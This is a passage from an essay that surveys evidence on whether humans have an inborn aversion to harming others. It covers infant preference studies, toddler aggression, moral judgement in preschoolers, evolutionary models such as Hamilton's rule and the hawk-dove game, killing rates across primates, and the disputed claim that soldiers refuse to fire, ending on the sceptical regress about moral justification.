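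A second version of the experiment, which uses a box, has replicated little better. A puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and another puppet either helps to lift the lid or slams it shut. In Hamlin and Wynn's original 2011 study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to repeat it in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. According to *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, 62.5% of their infants chose the helper in one attempt and 50% in the other. The entry also lists a 2026 paper by Rimol and colleagues, who found that 58% of 24 Norwegian and 57% of 30 Javanese nine-month-olds chose the helper. Neither result was significantly better than chance.

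Small studies like these can easily miss a weak preference. In a study of 24 infants, 18 have to choose the helper for the result to be significant on a standard two-sided test. If 60% of all babies prefer helpers, most such studies will not find a significant result. None of the four box results fell below 50%, as we would expect if there were a weak preference, but that hardly proves there is one.

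Hamlin's defenders have reasonably pointed to the change from live puppets to video. The infants in the 2007 study watched solid objects a short distance away and then reached for those same objects, whereas infants who watch a screen have to recognise a cardboard cut-out as the character they have just seen. The infants in Schlingloff and colleagues' study may also have seen too few repetitions, since their interest had fallen by only 22% by the end, and Hamlin's laboratory normally required a 50% fall. But in their first attempt, Salvadori and colleagues copied the original live puppet show as faithfully as they could, and the preference still wasn't significant. In 2018 Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled 26 published and unpublished studies and found no difference between live and filmed shows.

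Margoni and Surian found that infants preferred helpful characters overall. They also found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and close collaborators than in studies by independent laboratories, and warned that researchers may have left negative results unpublished. An experienced laboratory may be better at keeping babies calm and attentive. It may also unintentionally make many small decisions that favour the expected result. Pooling the studies can't separate these two explanations.

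*The Study of Early Social Evaluation* reviews the failed replications and offers a broader defence. It considers them alongside studies in which infants seemed to evaluate physical harm, resource sharing, comforting, imitation and dominance, and showed this in ways other than reaching. This range of studies strengthens the evidence because a flaw in the hill videos wouldn't affect a study of sharing, though less so if most of the studies are as small as the hill experiment and nobody has yet repeated them on a large scale.

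Some recent results do support the defence. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested babies at home over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits reappeared, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful one, which got about 61% of their attention. So infants can show a preference for a helper they see on a screen, at least with this story and when researchers measure looking instead of reaching.

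This ability was fragile, however. In a second experiment, with 48 infants, one of the two rabbits behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. The more helpful rabbit got 54% of the infants' attention on average, which was not significantly more than half, and the infants didn't seem to notice the change of behaviour. When the odd act came first, they showed no preference. Real people are much less consistent than these rabbits, so the ability would give a baby little guidance about a brother who sometimes returns the ball and sometimes steals it.

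### What a preference for helpers might be

Even when infants prefer the helper, they may not be judging its behavior. In the 2007 experiment, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Damian Scarf and three colleagues argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that infants like the bouncing and so like whichever character they associate with it. They found that when the climber bounced only after the hinderer pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

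Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied by comparing the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. Infants preferred the character that pushed the climber up only when the climber's eyes had pointed towards the top, which made its goal clear. If infants simply enjoyed the bouncing, the climber's gaze shouldn't have affected their preference.

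Another experiment from Hamlin's laboratory is harder to explain by association. Ten-month-olds watched a puppet repeatedly pick up one of two toys while two other puppets looked on. Later, both toys were behind doors, out of the puppet's reach. One onlooker lifted a door to let the puppet get the toy it had chosen before, and the other lifted a door to the toy it had ignored. The infants strongly preferred the first onlooker. When the onlookers had been offstage during the earlier choices, and so couldn't have known which toy the puppet liked, the infants had no preference. A rule such as "like whoever lets the puppet hold that toy" would have produced the same preference in both versions.

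If the result is sound, ten-month-olds take account of what a helper knows. It is unclear whether it would hold up under the scrutiny that the hill experiment received. Learning could also explain more of infants' choices than Hamlin allows. In 2022 Benton and Lapan argued that a simple neural network, which learns by association and has no moral concepts, can reproduce much of the pattern in those choices. Infants may not work this way, but the pattern alone can't rule it out.

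Infants may instead be noticing who is on whose side. A helper who pushes a climber uphill joins in what the climber was already doing, and an infant might like the helper for that. The helper might also look like the climber's friend. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with infants aged 14 and 15 months. One character helped a yellow ball push a boulder up a hill, and another got in its way. Later a wall blocked the ball's path, and either character might move the wall.

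The researchers assumed that infants look longer at events they don't expect. The 52 infants looked for about 21 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall and 17 seconds when the former helper did, as if they expected the helper to go on helping. When another 52 infants saw the same events with a new character in place of the ball, their looking times were almost equal (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). So the infants seemed to expect the helper to be loyal to the ball, but not to be kind to others.

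A failure to find a difference is weak evidence, because small children might simply lose track when a stranger appears. So in the last of four experiments, Pepe and colleagues looked for a result that only a belief about relationships would predict. A helper helped character B in preference to A, and C in preference to B. Then A and C needed help at the same time, a pairing the infants had never seen. The researchers concluded from looking times that the infants had worked out how much the helper cared about each character. An adult who sees a man carry his daughter's bags doesn't conclude that he would carry a stranger's. If infants reason similarly, their preference for helpers needn't involve any idea that helping is good.

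### Five-day-old babies

Three-month-olds have already had time to learn, so researchers have also tested newborns. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies at a hospital in Catania, Italy, who were on average five days old. Each baby sat on a parent's lap while two animations of plain grey balls played side by side for a minute, and then again with the sides swapped. In one experiment, one animation showed a ball approaching another ball, and the other showed a ball backing away from another. Of 18 babies, 14 looked longer at the approach.

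In the next experiment, a ball moved a little way up a slope and slipped back, twice, and then a second ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom. Again 14 of 18 babies looked longer at the helping than the hindering, for about 46 seconds in total compared with 30. Another 18 babies saw the same pushes applied to a ball that never moved on its own, and only six of them looked longer at the upward push. In a preregistered follow-up, the researchers showed the slope to 18 more babies, and again 14 looked longer at the helping.

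The study's great strength is how young the babies were. A five-day-old has seen little helping or hindering, and none before birth, so it is hard to explain how one could have learned the difference. But if babies looked at random, 14 or more out of 18 would favour the same side about 3% of the time, so each result on its own is only modest evidence. The follow-up also lacked the comparison with a ball that never moved by itself. The lead researcher was changing universities and lost access to newborns, so the team ran the social version first and never ran the comparison.

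That missing comparison matters because the original one had messy results. In the first minute, babies who saw the lifeless ball looked significantly longer at the downward push, for about 23 seconds against 13. In the social version, the preference for helping was strong in the first minute and gone in the second, whereas in the follow-up it held throughout. Such shifts are common in small samples and make it harder to say exactly what the babies were responding to.

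Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean approving, either. Pepe and colleagues took longer looking as a sign of surprise, while Woo and colleagues took it as a sign of liking. Researchers have reasons to interpret looking time differently in different set-ups, but those reasons don't tell us what a newborn's gaze means. A baby might look at the helping because the two balls move in harmony, which is pleasant to watch. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have been responding to social features, such as one ball going along with another, and not to anything moral. They also point out that parts of the adult visual system seem to distinguish helping from hindering, so newborns might do so without much thought.

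### Liking helpers and minding harm

Even if all these findings held up, they would show only that infants prefer some characters to others based on how those characters treat somebody else, not that infants mind hurting anyone themselves. A baby who chooses the helper is a spectator, like the website visitors who judged the man on the footbridge, and has no harmful act to refrain from.

Some of Hamlin's results don't look much like an aversion to harm. Hamlin reports that infants as young as five months prefer a character who harms a puppet that has hindered another to one who helps it. In another study, when a puppet was unlike the infants, they preferred characters who hindered it to characters who helped it. Toddlers under two took treats away from a puppet that had hindered another. Hamlin takes these results as evidence of an early readiness to punish, or of a tendency to like the enemies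 of one's enemies. Either would be useful in a group that has to deal with cheats.

Studies of aggression come closer to testing for an aversion to harming others. Schlingloff and colleagues mention experiments in which infants preferred victims to their attackers, and preferred characters who shielded a victim to those who stood by. But a baby who avoids an attacker may be protecting herself. To find out whether small children have this aversion, we have to look at how they react to real suffering and at their own hitting and biting.

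### Crying and comforting

Newborns often start to cry when they hear another newborn cry. Geraci and colleagues note that newborns are more distressed by another baby's cry than by a recording of their own or by similar sounds that aren't cries, and that some researchers call this a primitive form of empathy. In a 1982 experiment by Grace Martin and Russell Clark, calm newborns cried when they heard another newborn cry, but hardly cried when they heard the cries of a chimpanzee or an eleven-month-old.

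This is the best evidence for the first step in Blair's model, an unlearned dislike of another's distress. Ordinary conditioning doesn't explain it well. If a baby disliked crying only because she had learned to link it with her own hunger, her own cry should upset her most. But a recording of her cry may sound strange to her, since she normally hears her voice partly through her skull.

But a newborn who cries along with another may simply dislike the noise, which is the explanation Mencius ruled out, and feel no concern for anyone. Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, argue that empathy requires a child to understand that other people are separate from her and have their own feelings. They think this understanding begins at around 18 to 24 months, when children start to recognise themselves, and that there is no clear evidence of moral understanding before then. They also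 criticise the studies of helpers, fairness, aggression and the moral/conventional distinction.

Others put the beginning much earlier. A 2021 study by Maayan Davidov and colleagues, which Geraci and colleagues cite, found that infants as young as three months showed concern for others in distress, and that those who showed more concern later behaved more helpfully. A three-month-old's facial expression is open to interpretation. The later helpfulness is better evidence that the expression reflected concern, though general sociability might explain both.

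Children's behaviour becomes much easier to interpret in the second year. In a 1992 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, mothers recorded how their children reacted to other people's distress between the ages of about one and two. Over that year the children comforted, helped and shared more often and in more ways, and they more often made amends for distress they had caused. A toddler who brings a crying friend a blanket could have escaped the noise by walking away. Researchers use the same test with adults, checking whether they help when they could leave instead, to separate concern from discomfort.

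### Toddlers who hit

The same children hit, bite and pull hair. In a study published in 2016, the psychologist Audun Dahl interviewed mothers and observed families at home during the second year. He found that infants often used force when nobody had provoked them and they showed no sign of being upset. A baby might cheerfully bite his mother's shoulder or smack another child in the face. Such acts became less common towards the end of the second year.

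A toddler who hits someone cheerfully seems not to have an aversion to hitting yet, unless he enjoys it a great deal. A furious child who hits may have a strong aversion that his anger has overcome, just as an adult in the footbridge dilemma may recoil and push anyway. A calm child has no strong impulse to override an aversion, so even a weak one should stop him.

This is evidence against Greene's suggestion that people have an inborn aversion to close-quarters violence, though an inborn trait can appear late, as adult teeth do. Blair's model fits this more easily, because a one-year-old may not yet have learned that biting makes people cry.

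Richard Tremblay, a Canadian psychologist who has followed large groups of children from infancy, found that physical aggression becomes more common during the second and third years, usually peaks between about two and four, and then declines. In a 2004 study by Tremblay and his colleagues, mothers described the behaviour of 572 children at 17, 30 and 42 months. About 28% of the children showed little physical aggression, 58% showed a modest amount that rose with age, and 14% showed a lot, which also rose. In 2006 Sylvana Côté, Tremblay and others reported on more than 10,000 Canadian children aged two to eleven. About half were moderately aggressive as toddlers and became much less so, nearly a third were seldom aggressive, and about one in six remained highly aggressive.

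Tremblay concluded that children learn not to be aggressive more than they learn aggression from bad examples. Mothers' reports are limited because a mother sees little of what happens at nursery, but the behaviour she misses is unlikely to reverse the trend. The figures also measure how often children are aggressive, not how much damage they do, and a teenager who hits is far more dangerous than a two-year-old, even though he hits far less often.

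Children may hit less at five than at three partly because they are better able to ask for a toy, wait for it, and foresee what will happen if they grab it. A growing aversion to hurting people may therefore explain only part of the decline. At the age when aggression is most common, many children already comfort others and make amends. Concern for people in distress and willingness to hurt them evidently coexist for a couple of years, which suggests that children have to learn to connect another person's suffering with their own actions.

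Toddlers get plenty of moral instruction. According to Woo and colleagues' 2022 review, parents respond to a toddler's moral offences by talking about them and encouraging the child to think about the effect on others. Dahl and three colleagues reported in 2014 that mothers used a more intense, angrier tone when an infant hurt somebody, and a more fearful one when the infant did something dangerous to himself. So before he can talk much, a child hears the difference in his mother's voice between hurting someone and endangering himself. Anyone who thinks children hear too little to learn moral rules has to account for this. But because the victim's crying and the parent's anger usually occur together, observation alone can't show which of them teaches the child.

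### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them the questions that Blair put to prisoners. Judith Smetana, a developmental psychologist, asked such questions in 1981 of nursery-school children aged two and a half to nearly five. She showed them pictures of children hitting or taking toys, and breaking nursery rules, such as not sitting in the right place. The children thought hitting was more serious than breaking nursery rules, and were more likely to say it would be wrong even without a rule against it.

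In 1990 Smetana and Judith Braeges studied when children begin to make this distinction. At two years and two months, children didn't treat the two kinds of offence differently. At two years and ten months, they were more likely to say that a moral offence, rather than a conventional one, would also be wrong somewhere else. By three and a half, they were also more likely to say that it would be wrong even if there were no rule against it or an adult allowed it. The distinction could begin somewhat earlier, because a two-year-old might misunderstand a question like "Would it be all right if the teacher said so?" and still feel that hitting is different.

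Children therefore begin to call hitting wrong in itself at roughly the age when they hit the most. This suggests that we can't reliably infer a child's beliefs from his behaviour, or his behaviour from his beliefs. A three-year-old may sincerely say that hitting is wrong and then hit his sister soon afterwards.

How a toddler comes to that view is less clear. Smetana had also watched toddlers in day-care centres, in a study published in 1984. Both the other children and the staff reacted when one child hurt another or took his toy, but usually only the staff reacted when a child broke a nursery rule. A toddler could learn from this that some offences upset the victim and others upset only the adults, which is roughly what Blair thought the crying teaches. He could also learn it just by noticing who objects, without any special sensitivity to distress.

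In the same year, Smetana and two colleagues compared abused and neglected preschoolers with children who had suffered neither. All three groups considered moral offences more serious than breaches of convention, and the differences between them were small. An abused child has an adult at home who hits and gets away with it, so parental example can't be what teaches him that hitting is wrong. But he could still have learned it from other people, at nursery or elsewhere, or from being hit, since he knows better than most children how much it hurts.

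## Why natural selection might favour an aversion to harming, and how far it extends

An animal that can't bear to hurt others will sometimes go without food, mates or territory that a more ruthless rival would take. If the rival leaves more offspring as a result, natural selection should eliminate the aversion. So anyone who thinks that people inherit an aversion to harming, or even just a dislike of others' distress from which they might learn one, has to explain how that trait survived selection. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed several explanations. More than one could be right, but they make different predictions about whom people will be most reluctant to hurt.

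### Relatives and children

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how a gene can spread even though it makes its bearer give something up. A man's brother probably carries copies of many of his genes, so a gene that makes him help his brother may be helping copies of itself. Hamilton's rule is that natural selection favours the help when

r × B > C

C is the helper's loss and B is the relative's gain, both counted in surviving children. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share a particular gene through recent common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

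Holding back from harm can be treated as a form of help. Suppose a man could seize a field by crippling the person who farms it. The field would let him raise one more child, and the injury would leave the victim with three fewer. Selection favours sparing the victim if r × B, their relatedness multiplied by the three children saved, is more than the one child the attacker forgoes. For a full brother r × B is 1.5, so selection favours restraint. For a half-brother it is 0.75 and for a cousin about 0.38, so selection favours the attack. If the injury would leave the victim with ten fewer children, the figure for a cousin rises to 1.25 and selection favours sparing him too. It never favours sparing an unrelated victim, because r is 0.

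Two kinds of evidence fit the prediction that people are most reluctant to harm close relatives. In 2010 April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues varied who was standing on the side track in the switch case, and people were less willing to sacrifice a relative, a lover or a child. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson studied killings in Detroit in 1972 and found that people living with the killer were about eleven times as likely to be the victim if they were not his blood relatives. Limiting the comparison to people who lived together matters because killers tend to kill people who are nearby. But many of the unrelated victims were husbands and wives, and couples quarrel about things that brothers don't.

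An aversion that evolved to protect relatives could easily cover other people. Nobody can see genes, and the kibbutz children treated companions they had grown up with as if they were siblings. Johan van der Dennen, who studies the origins of war, suggests in *Human Ethology Bulletin* (2011) that killing within a small group may have done so much damage that a strong inhibition against it evolved, with a wide margin of error.

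Kinship does not always prevent fighting. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because only one can inherit the colony, according to the review *Game theory in biology*. The model in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* implies that selection can favour giving way in such a contest, even when that means death, but only if the two are closely related and the winner of a fight risks dying of its wounds.

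The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces concern for others to the care that mammals give their young. A mother who can't ignore her baby's crying is more likely to keep it alive. If concern for mates and friends evolved from the same mechanisms, other people's crying might distress her too. This would explain why signs of distress affect us so strongly, and it predicts that people will be most reluctant to hurt anyone who looks or sounds like an infant, related to them or not.

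It is plausible that the aversion to harming others grew out of care for one's own young, but this is hard to test. Oxytocin, which helps mothers bond with their young, made people more reluctant to shock a stranger in one experiment, though only when they were trying to avoid losing money. In other mammals, caring for one's own young need not protect anyone else's. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* describes how male lions that take over a pride often kill the young cubs of the males they have driven out, after which the mothers are ready to mate sooner.

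### The cost of a fight

An attacker can also get hurt. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to show how this risk could restrain animals that don't care about each other. In the hawk-dove game, a simple version of their idea, pairs of animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks.

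Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and an injury loses 10 points. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each averages −4. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves average 1 each.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If p is the proportion of hawks in the population, a hawk gets −4p + 2(1 − p) on average, which is 2 − 6p, and a dove gets 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/5. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population settles at 20% hawks, or at a state in which every animal fights a fifth of the time. In general, the proportion of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. If the prize is worth more than that loss, everyone should fight.

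The doves in this game hold back to protect themselves, so the model predicts reluctance to attack anyone who can hit back, but no reluctance to attack the helpless. Killing among primates seems largely to fit this prediction. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, collected records of 100 kinds of wild primate, including humans. Adults killed infants in 65% of them, adults from other groups in 22%, and adults from their own group in 19%. Researchers have studied infanticide more closely than other killing, which may explain part of the difference. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues reviewed killings by chimpanzees and found that the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one.

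But people also seem averse to harming those who can't retaliate, such as the stranger in Crockett's shock task or the baby in the smothering dilemma. The risk of injury is the best-tested of these explanations for why animals seldom fight to the death, though it does little to explain why people mind hurting the defenceless.

### Partners, punishers and bystanders

Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that animals can gain by helping others who will later help them in return. Someone who injures a companion loses whatever help that companion would have given. Others may hear about it and choose a gentler partner for the next hunt, so harming someone can put the attacker at a disadvantage even if the victim never gets a chance to retaliate. If this explains the aversion, people should be most reluctant to harm those they depend on, and less reluctant to harm people they will never meet again and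 whom nobody they know cares about.

In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested part of this. People placed more trust in someone who refused to sacrifice one person for several than in someone who approved, and gave the person who refused more money in a game where the recipient could keep it. This shows that a reluctance to harm can bring benefits now, though not that it did so for our ancestors. But people also hold back from harming others in Crockett's task, where nobody will find out what they chose. A defender of the reputation explanation can reply that someone whose aversion switched off whenever he thought he was unobserved would sometimes get caught, and that people may prefer partners who don't stop to calculate.

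The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers have long joined forces against bullies, first by mocking them, then by driving them out, and as a last resort by killing them. On his account, people who could control their aggression and had come to feel the group's rules as their own would have left more children. Richard Lee recorded an execution of this sort among the !Kung San of the Kalahari. The community ambushed a man who had killed several people, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility.

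The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that such executions gradually tamed our species, much as breeders tame animals. Strong selection can have this effect quickly. In the Soviet Union, Dmitri Belyaev and his successors bred only the tamest foxes in each generation, and within a few decades had foxes that sought out human company. But nobody knows how often people executed the violent 200,000 years ago, or how much the victims differed genetically from their neighbours. The explanation fits what anthropologists have seen among foragers, but researchers have not been able to test whether executions tamed our species.

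Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that moral condemnation evolved to help bystanders choose the same side in a quarrel. If the bystanders split evenly, the fight will be long and damaging for everyone, so each wants to be on the side that most of the others will join. If they always back the stronger party, they create a tyrant, and if they back their friends, they get feuds. They can avoid both problems by siding against whoever has broken a rule that everybody knows. This would explain why condemnation depends more on recognisable acts, such as hitting, than on the total harm done.

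In 2011 Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban tested a consequence of the view that moral judgements help bystanders take the same side in a dispute. Participants could take another person's money by acting, or get much the same result by letting a clock run out. They let the clock run out more often when a third person could punish them. So people seem to avoid the sort of harm that bystanders readily condemn. The experiment doesn't show why bystanders condemn it, and any well-known rule would let them coordinate equally well, even one unrelated to harm. The theory may help to explain judgements about harm, but it can't explain why newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry.

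### Lorenz's wolves and doves

In *On Aggression*, published in German in 1963, Konrad Lorenz argued that the animals best equipped to kill are the most inhibited about killing their own kind. A wolf can tear open another wolf's throat with one bite, so wolves would have died out without reliable inhibitions. Doves and hares can't kill so quickly, and the loser can usually get away, so they never needed such inhibitions. In an earlier book, Lorenz described caging two doves together and coming home to find that one had stripped the skin from the other's back.

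He thought humans were in the doves' position, and described man as "a basically harmless, omnivorous creature" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Our unarmed ancestors killed slowly, which gave the victim time to run or beg for mercy. People then invented weapons faster than inhibitions could evolve to match. A spear or gun can also kill from too far away for the killer to see the victim's signals of submission.

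As van der Dennen points out, Lorenz sometimes wrote as if humans lacked inhibitions against killing, and sometimes as if they had them but weapons bypassed them. His former student Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt took the second position. He held that people have an inborn inhibition against killing, which they feel as pity and which the same signals trigger in every culture. He thought armies could overcome it only by teaching soldiers to see the enemy as less than human.

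Both men tended to explain behaviour by its benefit to the species. Lorenz, for example, argued that without restraint there would be no more wolves. But a wolf that killed its rivals could leave more pups than one that spared them, even if wolves as a whole did worse, so selection would favour restraint only if it benefited the wolf itself or its relatives. The hawk-dove game shows how restraint can benefit the individual.

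Some well-armed animals behave as Lorenz expected. *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* notes that venomous snakes settle their disputes by wrestling, not biting. But *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that male fig wasps cut off one another's limbs and heads with their jaws. It also describes male worms that have no such weapons but coil around each other until one dies. Lorenz named the chimpanzee among the animals that can't kill each other with a single bite, and in the 1970s Jane Goodall watched a group of chimpanzees destroy a neighbouring group by beating its members to death one at a time.

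How much an animal stands to gain from a fight is a better guide to how dangerous the fight will be than how well armed the animal is. Theorists expect fatal fights when one victory decides most of an animal's lifetime reproduction. A male fig wasp may have to win all his mates inside one fig, and *Game theory in biology* reports that males injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

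### How often mammals kill their own kind

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) made a much broader comparison in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collecting causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. They found reports of killing within the species for almost 40% of them. On average, members of the same species caused about 0.3% of deaths. Such killing was rare among bats and whales but frequent among primates, and more common in species that live in groups or defend territories.

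Closely related species tended to have similar rates of lethal violence, so Gómez and colleagues could estimate a rate for humans from our position on the family tree alone. It came to about 2% of deaths, nearly seven times the average for mammals. The remains of prehistoric people who lived in bands and tribes gave a similar figure.

The comparison's results fit poorly with Lorenz's claim about weapons, though it did not test that claim directly. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reproduces a chart in which the meerkat, a small carnivore, kills its own kind at the highest rate of any species shown. More than 19% of meerkats are killed by other meerkats.

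It is harder to say what a death rate of 2% implies about an aversion to harming. In Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objects that an ability to kill is different from an innate tendency to do so. The count also combines war with murder, infanticide and execution, which people commit for very different reasons. Ferguson adds that no killings have been recorded among bonobos, one of our two closest living relatives, and that the teeth of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a possible human ancestor from about 4.4 million years ago, show almost no sign of fighting between males.

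The human rate of killing has also changed too fast for genes to explain. Ferguson reads the figures as showing that people in chiefdoms killed each other at around four times the prehistoric rate, while people in states kill each other less often than expected from the family tree. However strong or weak his aversion, a person may kill because his relatives expect him to join a feud, or never kill because the police would catch him. The death rate can rule out an inhibition that nobody ever overcomes, but not one that people sometimes overcome.

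### Soldiers who didn't fire

War seems to offer a better test, because soldiers have permission to kill and a strong reason to do it. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in combat fired at the enemy, and in some passages he put the figure at 15%. He said he learned this by interviewing whole companies soon after they fought.

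American Heritage (1989) describes how the claim was discredited. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany, thought it absurd and looked for the source. The historian Roger Spiller found that the number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed varied from about 400 to 603. Marshall's assistant, who was usually present, couldn't remember him ever asking who had fired, and his surviving notebooks contain none of the calculations he would have needed. Spiller concluded that the systematic data "appears to have been an invention". Marshall did question men thoroughly after the fighting on Makin Island in the Pacific, but according to the army's history of that battle, they shot too much.

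Canadian records support the same conclusion. In 1944 and 1945, infantry officers who had just come out of combat filled in questionnaires meant to improve training. In more than 150 of these, no officer reports that his riflemen failed to fire, and several complain that the men wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. An officer can't watch every rifleman, but he would have noticed if three quarters of them weren't firing.

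By then Dave Grossman, a former American army officer who taught psychology, had argued in *On Killing* (1995) that most men resist killing so strongly that many would die before overcoming it. His main evidence was Marshall's ratio. He also relied on a study of American soldiers in Normandy, in which 98% of those who survived 60 days of continuous combat had broken down mentally, and he took the other 2% to be natural killers. But men who have been under shellfire for two months have plenty of reasons to break down besides a reluctance to kill.

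Grossman's supporters also point to Gettysburg, where more than 90% of the 27,574 muskets abandoned on the field were loaded. Loading took about nineteen times as long as firing, so if the men had been firing steadily, only about 5% should have been loaded. Perhaps many of the men were only pretending to fight. But some may have loaded and been waiting for a target when they were shot or ran away, and in the din a frightened man might not notice that his musket had failed to go off.

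Even if Marshall's figure had been sound, it would not have shown that soldiers' reluctance to fire was an instinct. His own explanation was partly that civilisation teaches people to fear aggression so thoroughly that they hold back from firing. The biologist Michael Ghiglieri adds that soldiers who are reluctant to fight may be reluctant to die.

The remaining evidence is testimony, and van der Dennen collects accounts of both distress and pleasure in killing. The American marine William Manchester shot a Japanese sniper who was caught in his own harness and couldn't fight back. Manchester kept firing into the body, then shook, sobbed that he was sorry and vomited. A New Zealand soldier of the First World War called the butchery "joy unspeakable". The historian Joanna Bourke found men who described distress on one page of a diary and elation on another. Van der Dennen concludes that men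 are reluctant killers who, once they overcome that reluctance, can quickly go on to commit atrocities.

Soldiers seem less reluctant to kill people they can't see. Artillerymen and bomber crews rarely refuse to fire, as we would expect if the sight and sound of a victim, or the feel of attacking one, sets off the aversion. But gun crews also work in view of their comrades and are usually in less danger than riflemen, so distance may not be the only reason.

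### Planned killing and the limits of the group

Wrangham thinks people who argue about whether humans are naturally violent confuse two kinds of aggression. Impulsive aggression, which he calls reactive, is an angry response to a threat or an insult, as when a man punches a stranger for spilling his drink. Planned aggression, which he calls proactive, is calm and has a goal, as when men wait beside a path at dawn for an enemy. The attackers usually choose a moment when they are unlikely to get hurt. In Wrangham's view, humans have unusually little impulsive aggression and a great deal of planned aggression.

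The comparison with chimpanzees supports him. In 2006 he and two colleagues estimated that chimpanzees attack members of their own group at least a hundred times as often as people do, but that chimpanzees and small human societies have similar rates of killing between groups. Among primates generally, Majolo and colleagues found that species which squabble a lot are not noticeably more likely to kill. Selection could therefore have made people slow to lose their tempers without making them unwilling to kill.

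But a milder temper alone wouldn't produce the aversion seen in the experiments. Nobody had provoked the volunteers in the mock attacks or the deciders in Crockett's task, and both groups had time to think. People also dislike planned harm, then, and Boehm's account suggests a possible reason. A group that kills murderers has as much reason to kill those who plan their murders as those who kill in anger, so anyone who planned to harm a neighbour had the whole group to fear.

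None of this would protect an enemy, and an aversion to killing enemies would probably have been a handicap. Van der Dennen argues that a band of inhibited warriors would have done badly against a band of dedicated killers. He thinks the inhibition more likely evolved in peaceful life, since groups that killed every stranger on sight could never have traded or intermarried. The primatologist Christian Vogel denied that early humans had an inhibition that applied equally to the whole species, but his argument is compatible with one that is strong towards companions and weak or absent towards outsiders.

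Experiments support the idea that the aversion is weaker towards outsiders. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues let football fans watch another man receive painful shocks and offered them the chance to take on half of the pain themselves. They did so more often when he supported their own team than when he supported a rival. The study tested willingness to relieve pain, not reluctance to cause it, but the same concern for the victim probably affects both. The strangers in Crockett's task weren't identified as enemies, so people's generosity towards them doesn't show that they would be as careful with a member of a hostile tribe.

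Purification rites for warriors who had killed an enemy are weak evidence that the aversion extends beyond the group. Among the Papago of the American Southwest, a man who had killed in battle had to undergo sixteen days of purification before he could rejoin his people. A Pima warrior reportedly left the fight as soon as he had killed someone, to begin the rites. Sigmund Freud saw a bad conscience in such customs. James Frazer, who first collected them, thought the killer was trying to drive off or appease the dead man's ghost. That does seem to have been the purpose among the Jivaro and the Zulu, and a man could fear a ghost without regretting the killing.

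Majolo and colleagues found that primate species whose adults kill members of other groups are more likely to have adults that kill members of their own group (a correlation of about 0.5). This doesn't fit a clean line between insiders and outsiders. If evolution had produced a separate inhibition against killing companions, the two kinds of killing should be only weakly related. But the researchers could record only whether each kind had ever happened, and part of the correlation may arise because the longer people watch a species, the more likely they are to see both.

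Kin selection, choice of partners and the execution of aggressors all predict that the aversion to harming weakens at the edge of the group, so finding such a boundary doesn't tell us which explanation is right. They make different predictions about people near the boundary. If partner choice shaped the aversion, people should be less willing to harm a foreign trader whom everyone relies on than a useless cousin. If relatedness shaped it, they should be less willing to harm the cousin. If fear of punishment shaped it, they should be most willing to harm an outcast, because nobody would avenge him.

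## Whether an intuition can justify a moral claim without argument

Suppose Maria says it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge, and a friend asks why. She says it would be killing him. The friend asks why killing him is wrong if it would save five people, and she says nobody may use a person as a tool. The friend asks why not. Each answer is another moral claim that the friend can question in the same way, so it can look as if she was never justified in believing any of them.

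Ancient sceptics used this regress against beliefs of every kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) sets out a version about morality. Maria's belief is justified either because she could infer it from other beliefs or because it needs no inference. If she has to infer it, at least one of her premises must be moral, because facts about boxcars and falling bodies imply nothing about what she ought to do. She then needs a justification for that moral premise, and so on. The chain has to go on forever, return to a belief she already used, or stop at a belief that needs no support from other beliefs.

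Hardly anyone thinks an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. The sceptic also rejects circular reasoning, since anyone who doubts a conclusion has just as much reason to doubt it as a premise. And he rejects stopping at a belief held without a reason, since people with opposite convictions could each claim to need no reason for theirs. He concludes that nobody is ever justified in believing any moral claim.

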